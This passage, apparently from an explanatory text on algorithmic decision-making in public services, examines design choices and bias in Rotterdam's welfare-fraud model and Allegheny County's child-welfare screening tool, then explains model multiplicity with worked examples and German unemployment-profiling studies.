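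Decision trees need coded values, so the analysts had to convert caseworkers' written remarks into variables. For some comment fields, they recorded only whether the caseworker had made a remark, so "always friendly" and "hostile" would both have been coded as "true". Another variable counted the words in the caseworker's notes, and one of the trees splits cases by whether the count is above 170. Lighthouse Reports found that people with poor Dutch were less likely to have comments in fields such as "attitude", and that the lack of comments slightly raised the score of one of the profiles it tested.

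The analysts could instead have sorted the remarks into favourable, neutral and unfavourable, asked a second caseworker to check the sorting, or left the remarks out, so the coding is an elastic choice. A test on new cases could show which version predicts best. But the choice is also partly subjective, because the test could not settle whether an official's impression of someone's self-esteem should count towards a fraud investigation at all.

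Even a variable that looks factual can depend on an arbitrary code. Rotterdam stored each person's spoken language as a number, with codes for 265 languages. Many recipients had the code 0, and the city admitted that it did not know what this meant. A decision tree splits people by whether a number is above a cut-off, and at least one tree in the model splits the language code at 0.5, which separates people coded 0 from everyone else. People coded 0 were over-represented among the high scores.

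### What the label counted as fraud

The analysts trained the model on people the city had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "yes fraud" label covered both deliberate and accidental breaches of the rules, so the model could not learn to distinguish someone who hid a job from someone who misunderstood a form.

Rotterdam explained that recipients must by law report changes in their finances or living situation, and that it wanted to find unreported changes quickly, before it overpaid or underpaid people for long. A label that includes honest mistakes suits that aim quite well, but it is much harder to defend as a basis for treating people as suspected cheats. With the same label, the city could have responded to a high score by sending a letter or offering help with the paperwork.

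### Learning from past investigations

The people Rotterdam has investigated are not a representative sample of people on welfare. The city chose some at random and others after anonymous tips or for "theme" investigations into a particular group, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the training data were labelled "yes fraud", but only about 21% of the recipients whom the city picked at random had broken a rule.

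The way a city selects people to investigate can create a pattern in its data. Suppose that 20% of women and 20% of men on welfare have broken a rule. The city investigates 100 women after tips, which are right 60% of the time, and 100 men in a theme investigation that is no better than chance. It finds 60 violations among the women and 20 among the men. A model trained on these 200 cases will treat being a woman as a sign of fraud, although women and men break the rules equally often. If the city then investigates more women because of their scores and adds the results to the next year's training data, the pattern can persist. Rotterdam retrained its model every year on data that included cases the model had selected.

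Lighthouse Reports does not know which groups this affected in Rotterdam, but it found that young people were heavily underrepresented in the training data. People under 27 make up 6.93% of the city's welfare recipients, so a representative data set of the same size would have included about 880 of them, but the training data included only 52. Age was nevertheless the most important variable in the model, nearly three times as important as the next, and young people were one of the highest-scoring groups.

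The city could have trained the model only on its random investigations, or given them extra weight. The model would have had fewer cases to learn from and might have been noisier, but the cases would have resembled the people it had to score. Analysts also change the sample when they throw away incomplete records, as Idaho did before it built a formula for disability-care budgets.

### Scoring each person twice

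Lighthouse Reports could examine all this only because Rotterdam accidentally released real records. It had sent more than 100 freedom of information requests across a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city to release its model. The city refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead, but the file behind the charts contained the records, without names. Feathers notes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that six years passed between the model's launch and the first full public account of how it worked. The model's release later made a public web version possible too.

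The reporters first compared the groups without adjusting for other differences between them. They set the threshold at the score that marked off the top 10% of the training data, and about 17% of parents scored above it. Parents differ from other people in many ways, so this comparison did not show whether being a parent in itself raised a person's score.

To find out, the reporters made two copies of the whole data set, one in which nobody had children and one in which everyone had one child. They ran both copies through the model, so each person got two scores that could differ only because of the child. With one child each, about 11% of people scored above the threshold. Parenthood itself therefore explained only a small part of the 17%, and the rest came from characteristics that often go with it, such as having been in a relationship.

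Comparing real men and women understated the effect of gender. Women's scores were on average 0.01 higher than men's, but when the reporters changed only gender, the gap grew to almost 0.02. Other differences between the men and women in the data had partly offset the effect. Changing only age moved the average score much further, from 0.45 to 0.559. When the reporters set everyone's Dutch to poor, about 2.2 times as many people scored above the threshold as when they set it to good.

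In a model made of decision trees, the effect of one variable can depend on the others. Being a woman, for example, added 0.022 to the average score of people without children and 0.018 to that of people with children. Lighthouse Reports therefore also tested combined profiles, based partly on interviews with people whom the city had investigated. One profile was a mother with money problems, and another was an Arabic-speaking migrant man with poor Dutch who shared a home in a mostly migrant district. A third, a migrant mother, combined these two profiles.

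| Characteristics given to everyone in the data | Share above the threshold |
|---|---|
| No change | 10% |
| Man | about 9% |
| Woman | about 11% |
| Migrant man | more than 16% |
| Migrant mother | more than 26% |
| Mother with money problems, aged 28 | more than 28% |

The model was more than five times as likely to flag someone with the migrant mother's characteristics as someone with those of a single Dutch man. No single variable produced a gap that large. Analysts who checked one variable at a time could have judged each effect tolerable and missed the combined effect on a person with several of these characteristics.

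### How far the test goes

The test shows how the model responded to a characteristic, but not whether that response was wrong, because the training data the reporters received did not include the labels. If young people break the rules more often, an accurate model will give them higher scores. The reporters could not check whether women and men with the same score had broken the rules equally often.

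Some of the people the reporters created were unlikely to exist, such as a person over 60 with a very young child. The threshold they used was also too high, because it was based on the training data, where scores were higher than among recipients in general. With an estimate of the real threshold, the share of "migrant mothers" above it rose from 26% to nearly 50%. The reporters repeated the tests on artificial data that resembled the original. Most results were similar, but in the simple comparison of groups, men were now slightly more likely than women to be flagged. All the results are for the model used in 2020 and 2021, which shared about 70% of its variables with an earlier version.

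The model was not very good at finding violations, which makes its bias harder to defend. Rotterdam's internal documents described it as 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. If this means that it found 1.5 times as many violations, 1,000 investigations would have turned up about 315 instead of 210, and the other 685 people would have been investigated without having broken any rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the model's performance for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing". That is harsher than the city's figure supports, since 105 extra findings would be a real gain, but the gain is small given the use of 315 variables of personal information and the possibility of a home visit.

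Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. Its code had long contained a script to check whether the model selected too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. Later internal assessments found bias, which the city could not remove. It came to regard the Dutch-language variables as an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background, though it pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also have trouble reading and writing. The city changed the selection of variables four times before it stopped using the model in 2021.

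## Choosing variables and combining scores: the child-welfare tool in Allegheny County

Rotterdam's model gave each welfare recipient a separate score. A report to a child-protection hotline typically concerns several people in one home, so analysts modelling such reports have to decide how to combine the scores of several children, as well as which variables to use. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, faced both choices with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which its hotline staff have used since August 2016. The county has shared data with critics as well as with the evaluators it hired, so outsiders have been able to rerun the tool with some of the choices changed.

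### From a phone call to a recommendation

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse, including physical and sexual abuse. Hotline staff have discretion over reports of neglect, truancy or a parent's substance use, which make up about four in five, and the tool informs only those decisions. A caseworker known as a call screener takes down the report, lists the people in the household and looks them up in a county database, which holds child-welfare, jail, juvenile-probation and behavioural-health records among others. The tool then produces a recommendation in four steps:

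1. For each child on the report, a statistical model estimates the probability that the county will remove the child from home within two years.
2. The tool converts this probability into a score from 1 to 20. The developers divided the children in their test data, which came from reports made between 2010 and 2014, into 20 equal groups by estimated probability. A score of 20 means that the child would have been in the top 5% of that data.
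3. The tool takes the highest score among all the children, whether or not the report names that child as the alleged victim.
4. County policy turns the result into a "protocol". If the highest score is 18 or above and at least one child is under 16, the report falls under the high-risk protocol, and the default is to investigate. If the highest score is 12 or below and every child is at least 7, it falls under the low-risk protocol, and the default is to take no further action. All other reports have no protocol.

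Under either protocol, the screener sees a label instead of a number (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Supervisors can override the default and regularly do. The caseworker who investigates the family never sees the score.

The first version also had a second model, which predicted whether someone would report the child again. Screeners saw the higher of the two models' scores. The county later stopped predicting repeat reports because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

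### A "rather arbitrary" cut-off

The developers, a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, had about 800 variables on nearly 77,000 past reports and needed a rule for choosing which variables to keep. In a footnote to their 2017 report on the first version, they called their cut-off "rather arbitrary" and said they had found it by "trial and error". *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit of the tool by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, begins with this footnote. The auditors point out that the cut-off could have determined whether a family's mental-health diagnoses or past eligibility for benefits affected its chance of an investigation.

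For Version 2 the developers used a more systematic method, a logistic regression with a "lasso" penalty. The method chooses the weights *β* that minimise

−log *L*(*β*) + *λ* Σ|*βⱼ*|

The first term is smaller when the weights fit the past cases better. The second grows with the size of the weights, and a larger *λ* pushes more of them to exactly zero, which removes those variables from the model. The developers tried a series of values for *λ* and took the largest one whose AUC was within one standard error of the best. This is easier to defend than trial and error, but *λ* remains an elastic choice, because the value with the best AUC would usually have kept more variables and a still larger one would have kept fewer. The rule also treats a jail record and a date of birth alike, because it selects variables only by how much they help the prediction.

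The auditors obtained a dataset, without names, of about the same size and content as the developers' own. They also obtained the model's weights and three months of live data from early 2021. They did most of their analysis on the model in use in July 2021, which they call Version 2.1. They asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when they published.

By then the county was using Version 3, which, as far as the auditors knew, kept several of the design choices they had studied. On 31 October 2026 the county's web page on the tool, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still described it as in use but did not name a version. Version labels are unreliable anyway. The county's 2024 paper labels scores from July 2019 to December 2020 "V3", although the auditors' account implies that Version 2 or 2.1 was in use then. The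 web page also describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", but in 2024 the county gave the target as removal from home. Unless the county has since changed the target, the page describes a proxy for harm as if it were harm itself.

### Three children, one score

The auditors use an invented family to show how much the third and fourth steps matter. The family's three children are aged 5, 10 and 15 and score 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The report is about the 5-year-old.

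| What the tool could show | Result for this family |
|---|---|
| A score for each child | 5, 10 and 18 |
| The alleged victim's score | 5 |
| The average score | 11 |
| The highest score | 18 |
| The county's protocol | High risk: investigate by default |

All but the average come from the audit. If the eldest child had scored 17, or had lived with a grandparent and not been on the report, no protocol would have applied to the family. Different children can meet the two conditions for the high-risk protocol. For example, it applies to a household with a 17-year-old who scores 18 and a toddler who scores 2.

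There are good reasons to use the highest score. The county had a policy of assessing every child on a report long before it had the tool, and it makes one decision for all of them. If it used an average, several siblings' low scores could mask the high score of a child in real danger. The drawback is that the highest score tends to rise with the number of children. The scale is built so that about 15% of the children in the test data score 18 or above. If siblings' scores were independent, the chance that at least one of *n* children scored that high would be 1 − 0.85ⁿ, which is 28% for two children, 39% for three and 56% for five. The real increase is smaller because siblings share parents and much of their history, so their scores tend to be similar.

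The auditors found that when each child was scored separately, similar shares of Black and non-Black families received each score, except at 1 and 20. Under the household protocol, 33% of Black households were "high risk", compared with 20% of other households. The auditors counted a household as Black if anyone on the report was recorded as Black, following the county's practice. Larger households are more likely to meet that definition, but Black households also scored higher on average than other households of the same size, so size does not explain the gap.

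A single label also does not show how uncertain the prediction is. According to the audit, fewer than half of children with the highest possible score are later removed from home. A screener who sees only "high risk" cannot tell how likely removal is or which child's score produced the label.

### Testing on children, acting on households

The developers generally tested the tool one child at a time, checking whether the county had removed the child within two years. If the county removes none of the three children in the example, a tool with a threshold of 18 is wrong about one child and right about two, but its single decision about the household is wrong. If the county instead removes the 5-year-old, who scored 5, the tool is wrong about two children, because it missed the 5-year-old and wrongly flagged the 15-year-old, but its decision about the household is correct.

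Household-level testing can therefore make the tool look better or worse, and only real data can show which effect is larger. The auditors tried six combinations of methods for scoring families and counting outcomes. The tool often did best when they measured it as the developers had. Methods closer to how the county uses the tool sometimes produced a lower AUC, a higher false positive rate and larger racial gaps.

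They also used the cross-AUC, which is the chance that a child whom the county later removed from home scores higher than a child from another group whom it did not remove. An ordinary AUC for each race can miss errors in how the tool ranks Black children relative to white children, because it only compares children of the same race, while the hotline ranks all children on one scale. The tool performed significantly worse for Black people on the cross-AUC under all six combinations.

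The auditors do not treat any of these results as proof that the tool is fair or unfair. The outcome in every test is the county's own decision to remove a child, and the tool helps determine which families the county investigates.

### Records a family cannot shed

Some of the tool's variables, which the developers call "ever in" variables, record whether anyone in the household has *ever* been in a county system. Once such a variable is 1, it stays 1. A parent who spent one night in the county jail fifteen years ago, without a conviction, has the same value as one who left it last week. For public benefits, enrolment in the state's Medicaid programme is enough to set the variable to 1, even if the person never used it.

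| Household has ever had a record of | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| County jail | 65% | 40% |
| At least one public benefit programme | 97% | 80% |

To find out what these records add, the auditors retrained the model without them. The full model had an AUC of 0.739, and removing either the juvenile-probation data or the "ever in" variables lowered it to 0.737. In 1,000 pairs of a removed child and one who stayed at home, the full model would score the removed child higher in about two more pairs than either reduced model.

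The effect on some families was larger. Among families with a juvenile-probation record, the share that the tool labelled high risk fell by over 10% when that data was removed. Among reports that listed five or more people, the tool recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others. Removing the "ever in" variables narrowed this gap from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

The AUC probably changes so little because other variables, such as earlier child-welfare reports, carry much of the same information. That would also explain why most of the racial gap remained. An agency can drop these records with almost no loss of accuracy, but doing so probably won't make the results much more equal on its own. Since models with and without the records are about equally accurate, a case of model multiplicity, the agency has to decide on other grounds. Whether a teenager's probation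 record should make the county more likely to investigate a report about a younger sibling is a subjective choice, and the county could have asked the public about it.

The behavioural-health records are also a problem because they come only from public services, so a parent who pays for a private therapist probably has no record. The auditors found people in the data whose model variables differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a behavioural-health record. Those with the record scored up to three points higher, enough to turn a 15 into an 18. Retraining the model without these records again reduced the AUC by less than 0.01.

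However, a permanent record does not always count against a family. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) cites a county document on the tool, according to which receiving benefits was associated, for 45% of families, with a lower score than similar families had without benefits. Technical convenience also influenced which records counted. Version 2 left out some benefits data because the file format had changed.

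### The county's case for the tool

The county's main argument for the tool is that screening without it was worse. Before 2016, call screeners had to search the same records by hand, with no assessment tool. They could not make sense of all the records in the time available, and their decisions were inconsistent. According to the county, they sent almost half of the lowest-risk cases for investigation and screened out one in four of the highest-risk ones. The county's charts for that period measure risk by the tool's scores, so these figures are clearer evidence that the screeners disagreed with the model than that they were wrong.

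A comparison from California is stronger evidence, though two of the tool's developers co-wrote it. A similar model and the checklist already in use there each flagged the 7% of children they rated at highest risk. Of the children the model flagged, 74.9% later went into foster care, compared with 50.3% of those the checklist flagged.

Before the launch, the county also commissioned an ethical review from Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, which its Department of Human Services published in *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). Dare and Gambrill argue that every ethical question about the tool requires comparing it with the alternatives, because someone will make these decisions with or without it, and they judge predictive models "more accurate than any alternative". They support using relatives' records partly because a call has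 already given the county a reason to look, and because a diligent screener could have looked up the same information. But they ask for rules on how staff use information about people who are not the main concern of the call.

Dare and Gambrill accept that the county's data may reflect racial bias. They compare the tool with predictive policing, in which officers stop young Black men because officers stopped them before. They think the Allegheny tool differs because a high score leads to a closer look at the family and an offer of help. This argument depends on investigations actually helping families. Cheng and colleagues quote a statement in the tool's own documentation that an investigation "has some potentially deleterious effects on families". If a family experiences the visit mainly as a threat, the tool more closely resembles predictive policing.

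Researchers at Stanford University have evaluated the tool twice for the county. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of the first evaluation, which covered Version 1, accuracy improved for the children the county investigated but may have fallen slightly for those it screened out. The racial gap in investigations narrowed, but the racial gap in accuracy may have widened.

The second evaluation compared about 20,000 children reported between October 2019 and March 2021 with about 31,000 reported before the launch. According to the county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (September 2023), the county investigated fewer low-risk and more high-risk children than before. The gap between Black and white children shrank by 32% for investigations, 92% for cases opened and 100% for removals, but the summary marks only the change in cases opened as statistically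 significant. Other policy changes and Covid-19 also fell within the period and may have affected the results. For example, the share of investigations that led to an open case dropped by 20%, but it also dropped by 18.4% for abuse reports, which the tool does not affect.

The county's summary presents these results alongside a 2023 study by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, which found that the tool had cut the racial gap in investigations by 46%, a statistically significant change. The county calls this study independent, although Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment at another agency, found that giving staff access to a risk score reduced the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children.

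These findings are compatible with the audit because the evaluators compared the tool and its accompanying policies with staff who had no tool, while the auditors compared the tool with other versions of itself. The county may have narrowed the racial gap since 2015 and still have a wider one than it would with a different way of combining scores.

### When staff overrule the tool

The county's other defence is that people make the decisions. To measure how much difference this makes, Cheng and colleagues compared the actual decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a policy of investigating every report that scored 15 or above, which the county has never proposed. Using the score alone, the county would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. With staff deciding, the gap was 9 points.

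In April 2022 the county told the researchers that its analysts used different data, with a more reliable way to identify each child and a different rule for excluding families who already had an open case. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) then repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

| | First analysis | Second analysis |
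|---|---|---|
| Child records after the launch | 51,750 | 35,697 |
| Racial gap, staff before the tool | 11.3 points | 7.8 points |
| Racial gap, tool alone | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Racial gap, staff with the tool | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Accuracy, tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy, staff with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The main result held, but the accuracy comparison reversed, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew their earlier conclusion that the tool was more accurate than the staff. Choices about cleaning data can evidently change the evaluation of a system as well as the system itself. The new figures also suggest that the racial gap changed little when the county introduced the tool, from 7.8 to 7.1 points. The 17.9-point gap for the tool alone is close to a worst case, because in the first analysis a threshold of 15 gave the second-largest gap of any threshold from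 10 upwards. Staff decisions had a smaller gap than the tool alone at every threshold tested.

The researchers also observed and interviewed 13 call screeners and supervisors in 2021. Many thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's past contact with public agencies and too little to the allegation itself. One caseworker wanted to screen out a report with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would have achieved nothing. Because Black families in the county have more contact with public agencies, such corrections can narrow the racial gap even when screeners don't consider race.

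A technical fault gave a more direct test of whether staff notice wrong scores. For more than a year after the launch, the tool sometimes read existing records as zero and showed the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen. Staff were good at catching scores that were too low. Reports that should have had a "mandatory" flag for investigation went forward at about the same rate however low the displayed score was.

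Staff were less good at catching false alarms. They chose to investigate 66% of all reports with a mandatory flag and 57% of those flagged only because of the fault, so they treated the mistaken flags with only somewhat more suspicion. These screeners had learned the job before the tool existed and could look up the correct records themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

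Staff in Douglas County, Colorado, seem to have taken much less notice of a similar tool. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of meetings there at which caseworkers, some of them with access to a score, discussed 207 reports. They found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and no significant association between scores and decisions. Caseworkers dismissed mid-range scores as uninformative. When a score conflicted with their own judgement, they usually explained it away by citing information the model could not have.

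This is weak evidence about Allegheny County, because the Douglas County teams looked at the score only after they had discussed the case, and no score required them to do anything. In Allegheny County, a score of 18 changes the default, and a supervisor has to act to reverse it. Some Allegheny screeners have told researchers that they feel pressure to follow the tool, or are reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it.

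Staff discretion therefore weakens the effect of the design choices without cancelling it. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that before the launch, staff investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for a mandatory flag, and after it they investigated 71% of the reports that qualified. If the high-risk label has a similar effect on families who get it only because the tool uses the highest score in the household, about 13 more in every 100 of them will be investigated. This estimate is rough because such families may differ from the rest and the county has changed its protocols several times.

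Staff also cannot correct modelling choices they do not know about. The county acknowledged in its 2024 paper that screeners did not know which data went into the score or how the model weighted them, and that some reran the model with slightly different details to try to work this out. How well screeners' judgement protects a family depends partly on who handles the call. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), which also used Allegheny data, found that senior call screeners consistently sent a larger share of reports for investigation.

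## Choosing among models that are equally accurate

Allegheny County could have dropped juvenile-probation records from its tool and still ranked children almost as accurately, but the tool would have labeled different families high-risk. Such disagreement between similarly accurate models, called model multiplicity, also occurs when analysts agree on the target, the records and the variables. The agency then can't use accuracy to choose between the models.

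### Why equally accurate models disagree

Two models can be equally accurate but wrong about different people, because accuracy is an average over everyone they assess. If a model is right about eight of ten people, there are 45 different pairs it could be wrong about. An ordinary type of model cannot produce all 45 patterns of mistakes, because it must treat people with identical records alike, but it can usually produce several.

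The data often don't favour one pattern over another. If older people in the records have mostly worked for longer, one model can rely on age and another on years of work, and both predict well for typical people. But their predictions differ for a 50-year-old who has worked for only three years. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, also attribute such differences to noise in the records, such as inconsistent decisions by past officials, and to randomness in training.

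Many different models can be about equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of a killing, so researchers call the models that perform nearly as well as the best one the *Rashomon set*.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposed two measures of how much such models disagree. Both start with a baseline model *h*₀, the one the agency would normally use, and a tolerance *ε*. The competing models are all those of the same type whose error rate is at most *ε* higher than the baseline's.

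*Ambiguity* is the share of people whose result changes under at least one competing model. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of people whose results change when the agency switches to a single competing model. For *n* people with records *xᵢ*:

ambiguity = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxₕ **1**[*h*(*xᵢ*) ≠ *h*₀(*xᵢ*)]

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/*n*) Σᵢ **1**[*h*(*xᵢ*) ≠ *h*₀(*xᵢ*)]

The term **1**[…] equals 1 if the two models disagree about person *i* and 0 if they agree. Ambiguity takes the maximum separately for each person, so the changes can come from different models. For discrepancy, all the changes must come from a single model.

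Suppose the invented town's benefits office has ten applications but time to check only four. It uses Model A, and its analysts also trained Models B and C.

| Applicant | Real error? | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Check | Check | Check |
| 2 | Yes | Check | Check | No check |
| 3 | Yes | Check | No check | Check |
| 4 | Yes | No check | Check | Check |
| 5 | No | Check | Check | No check |
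| 6 | No | No check | No check | Check |
| 7 to 10 | No | No check | No check | No check |

Each model is right about eight of the ten applicants. Switching from A to B changes the results of applicants 3 and 4, and switching from A to C changes those of 2, 4, 5 and 6. The discrepancy is therefore four in ten. The ambiguity is five in ten, because switching from A to at least one of the other models would change the result for each of applicants 2 to 6.

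Accuracy limits how much the models can disagree. When two models make opposite yes-or-no predictions about someone, exactly one is wrong, so the number of people they disagree about can't exceed their combined number of mistakes. If the baseline's error rate is *R*, the discrepancy is at most 2*R* + *ε*. In the example, the limit is 2 × 20% + 0 = 40%, and Model C reaches it because it shares no mistakes with Model A. Models can therefore disagree more when outcomes are hard to predict, as many are in public services.

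Marx and colleagues computed both measures on data about criminal defendants that the newsroom ProPublica had used to examine COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one changed the predictions for over 17% of people, and 44% would get a different prediction from at least one such model. These figures are worst cases. To measure ambiguity, the researchers searched for the most accurate model that would reverse each individual person's prediction, and an analyst who trains a handful of models may never come across most of these models. But the researchers searched only linear models, and including other types could only have raised the figures.

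The tolerance, meaning how much less accurate a model can be and still count as equally accurate, is itself a judgement call. Marx and colleagues advise against setting it to zero, because a model that did slightly worse on past cases may do better on new ones. Two models can also agree on every yes-or-no result but give the same person conflicting risk scores, according to *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022). This matters if caseworkers see the scores or the agency later changes the threshold for a yes.

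### Four types of model for German job seekers

Public employment services in several countries use statistical models to predict which newly unemployed people will be out of work for a long time, so that they can offer help early. Germany relies mainly on caseworkers' judgement, but in *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact*, Kern, Bach and colleagues (2024) built such models from German records, for research only, to see how the analysts' choices would affect the results.

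They used a 2% sample of administrative records that cover about 80% of the German labour force. The sample contained 303,724 people who became unemployed at least once between 2010 and 2016, with 643,690 spells of unemployment between them. The models predicted whether a spell would last more than a year, as 15.2% did. They used 157 variables, such as age, education, last job, and earlier work and benefits.

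The researchers compared four types of model: logistic regression, penalised logistic regression (which shrinks the weights, as Allegheny's Version 2 did), random forests and gradient boosting. They trained each type on all earlier years or only the most recent one, and with or without gender and nationality, which made 16 models. They applied three rules for who would get support: the 10% of spells with the highest scores, the highest 25%, or the middle half. The third rule imitates a system planned in Austria, which reportedly aimed help at people with middling prospects. This produced 48 sets of predictions for each test year, 2015 and 2016.

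A companion paper, *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling* (Bach, Kern and colleagues, 2023), compares the lists. The table shows the results for 2016 under the 10% rule, which selected 8,972 of 89,710 spells. The models were trained on data from 2010 to 2015 and did not use gender or nationality.

| Model | AUC | Correct predictions | Selected spells that lasted over a year | Long spells found | Share of list also selected by gradient boosting |
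|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.700 | 83.7% | 32.8% | 25.6% | 62% |
| Penalised regression | 0.760 | 84.2% | 35.1% | 27.4% | 72% |
| Random forest | 0.763 | 84.5% | 36.6% | 28.6% | 79% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.770 | 84.6% | 37.2% | 29.0% | 100% |

The last column shows the share of each list that is also on the other, calculated from the Jaccard similarity *J* that Bach and colleagues report. *J* is the number of spells on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For two lists of equal length, the share is 2*J*/(1 + *J*), so the similarity of 0.651 between the random forest and gradient boosting becomes 79%.

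As in the housing-benefit example, the share of correct predictions is a poor way to judge the models, because an agency that selected nobody would have been right 87.2% of the time, more often than any of them.

Plain logistic regression was clearly less accurate, which partly explains why it disagreed with the other models. The other three were close in accuracy. If the agency switched from penalised regression to gradient boosting, it would find about 190 more long spells, but about 2,530 of the 8,972 places would go to different spells, or about 13 for each extra long spell found. People selected by penalised regression had earned an average of about €25 a day in their last job, compared with €29 for those selected by gradient boosting. The lists overlapped more under the 25% rule, with these two models sharing 84% of their selections.

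The models also differed in how they treated foreign nationals. The next table shows how many percentage points more or less likely the models were to select the spells of non-German job seekers than those of Germans. The figures come from an earlier version of the study, Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021), *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*.

| Model | Highest 10% | Highest 25% | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
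| Logistic regression | −7 | +1 | +20 |
| Penalised regression | −6 | −9 | +23 |
| Random forest | −6 | −13 | +19 |
| Gradient boosting | −6 | −12 | +23 |

In reality, non-Germans' spells were 2 points less likely to last over a year. Most of the models exaggerated this difference under both high-risk rules, although none used nationality. Part of the gap was error, as Kern and colleagues found that under these rules the models missed a larger share of long spells among non-Germans than among Germans. The rule that targets the middle half reversed the gap for all four models. The gaps between women and men were smaller, at most 7 points.

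The choice of training period usually mattered less. Training gradient boosting on 2015 alone lowered its AUC from 0.770 to 0.763 but also narrowed the nationality gap under the 25% rule from 12 points to 8. Including gender and nationality as variables hardly changed accuracy. The researchers tried only one definition of long-term unemployment and one way of filling in missing values, so they could well have found more disagreement with a broader comparison.

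### Results that depend on chance

Two analysts who make all the same choices can still end up with different models, because training usually involves randomness. For example, the computer may randomly select which past cases to train on or the order in which it processes them.

Jain and colleagues measured the effect of such draws on the partly synthetic hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. In one of their simulations, a care programme had places for 250 of 1,000 patients. About 320 qualified because they would have at least two chronic illnesses in the coming year.

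The team used a procedure from Cooper and colleagues to train many neural networks, each on a different random draw from the same training data. Nearly 1,000 of them performed about as well as the best, and they produced nearly 1,000 different lists of patients. Reshuffling the order of the data during training had a smaller effect. About 960 models performed nearly equally well, and they produced about 75 different lists.

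Two lists may differ by only one patient, so the number of different lists is a poor measure of how much any one patient's result varies. Cooper and colleagues' measure of consistency is more informative. If a share *p* of the models select a patient, two models drawn at random agree about her with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This probability is 1 if all or none of the models select her, 0.82 if nine in ten do, and 0.5 if half do, which makes her result as unpredictable as a coin toss.

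Agreement averaged about 95% across all patients. With 250 places for 1,000 patients, two lists therefore typically disagree about 50 people, 25 of whom are only on the first list and 25 only on the second. One place in ten depends on which model the hospital happens to use. The disagreement is unevenly spread, because patients whom every model ranks near the top get a place whichever model is used.

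### Is an arbitrary result a wrong?

Researchers disagree about whether a job centre wrongs a woman if it uses one model to refuse her a training place and another, equally accurate model would have selected her.

Some think it has, because it had no good reason to use the model that refused her instead of the one that would have helped her. Jain and colleagues describe this as a common view in research on ways to combine models. Marx and colleagues argue that, because of multiplicity, people whose predictions depend on the choice of model should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result.

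Creel and Hellman define arbitrariness differently. Jain and colleagues, including Creel, explain that a model is arbitrary on this definition only if it doesn't serve the decision-maker's purposes. A near-equal model serves them as well as any other, so the refusal isn't arbitrary. The harm comes from repetition. If every employer in a city screens applicants with the same software, they will all turn down a person whom it ranks too low, so an error that would have lost her one job keeps her out of work.

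Creel and Hellman's concern about systematic exclusion applies to a single public agency that uses a single model at least as much as to a private market, because a benefit claimant can't turn to another agency. If the agency scores her with the same model whenever she registers as unemployed, she may miss out on help repeatedly for the same reason.

The two views still differ over a single refusal. Jain and colleagues discuss a theory of fairness that could support the woman's complaint even if the model is not arbitrary. On this theory, people can have claims to a good, for instance because they need it, and a fair system satisfies those claims in proportion to their strength. Two people with equal need should then have an equal chance of a place, but a ranking that always puts one of them slightly ahead gives the other no chance. Someone who thinks an agency owes people only a sensible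 procedure will reject this argument, and measuring accuracy cannot settle the disagreement.

It may also matter whose results are unstable. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) ask in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* whether instability is harmful if it affects only very uncertain predictions, or if it affects all groups equally. If women's results depended on the choice of model more often than men's, that could be unfair to women as a group, whether or not it is unfair to individuals. An agency can check this by calculating ambiguity separately for each group.

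### Averaging models and drawing lots

An agency can average the scores of many models that are about equally accurate, so that no one random draw decides a person's result. In the example with ten applicants, at least two of the three models select applicants 1 to 5. Checking all five would make one mistake, while each model alone makes two. But the office has time for only four checks. Applicant 1 has three votes and applicants 2 to 5 have two each, which leaves four people tied for three checks. Averaging the risk scores instead of counting votes would usually break the tie, but perhaps by margins too small to mean much.

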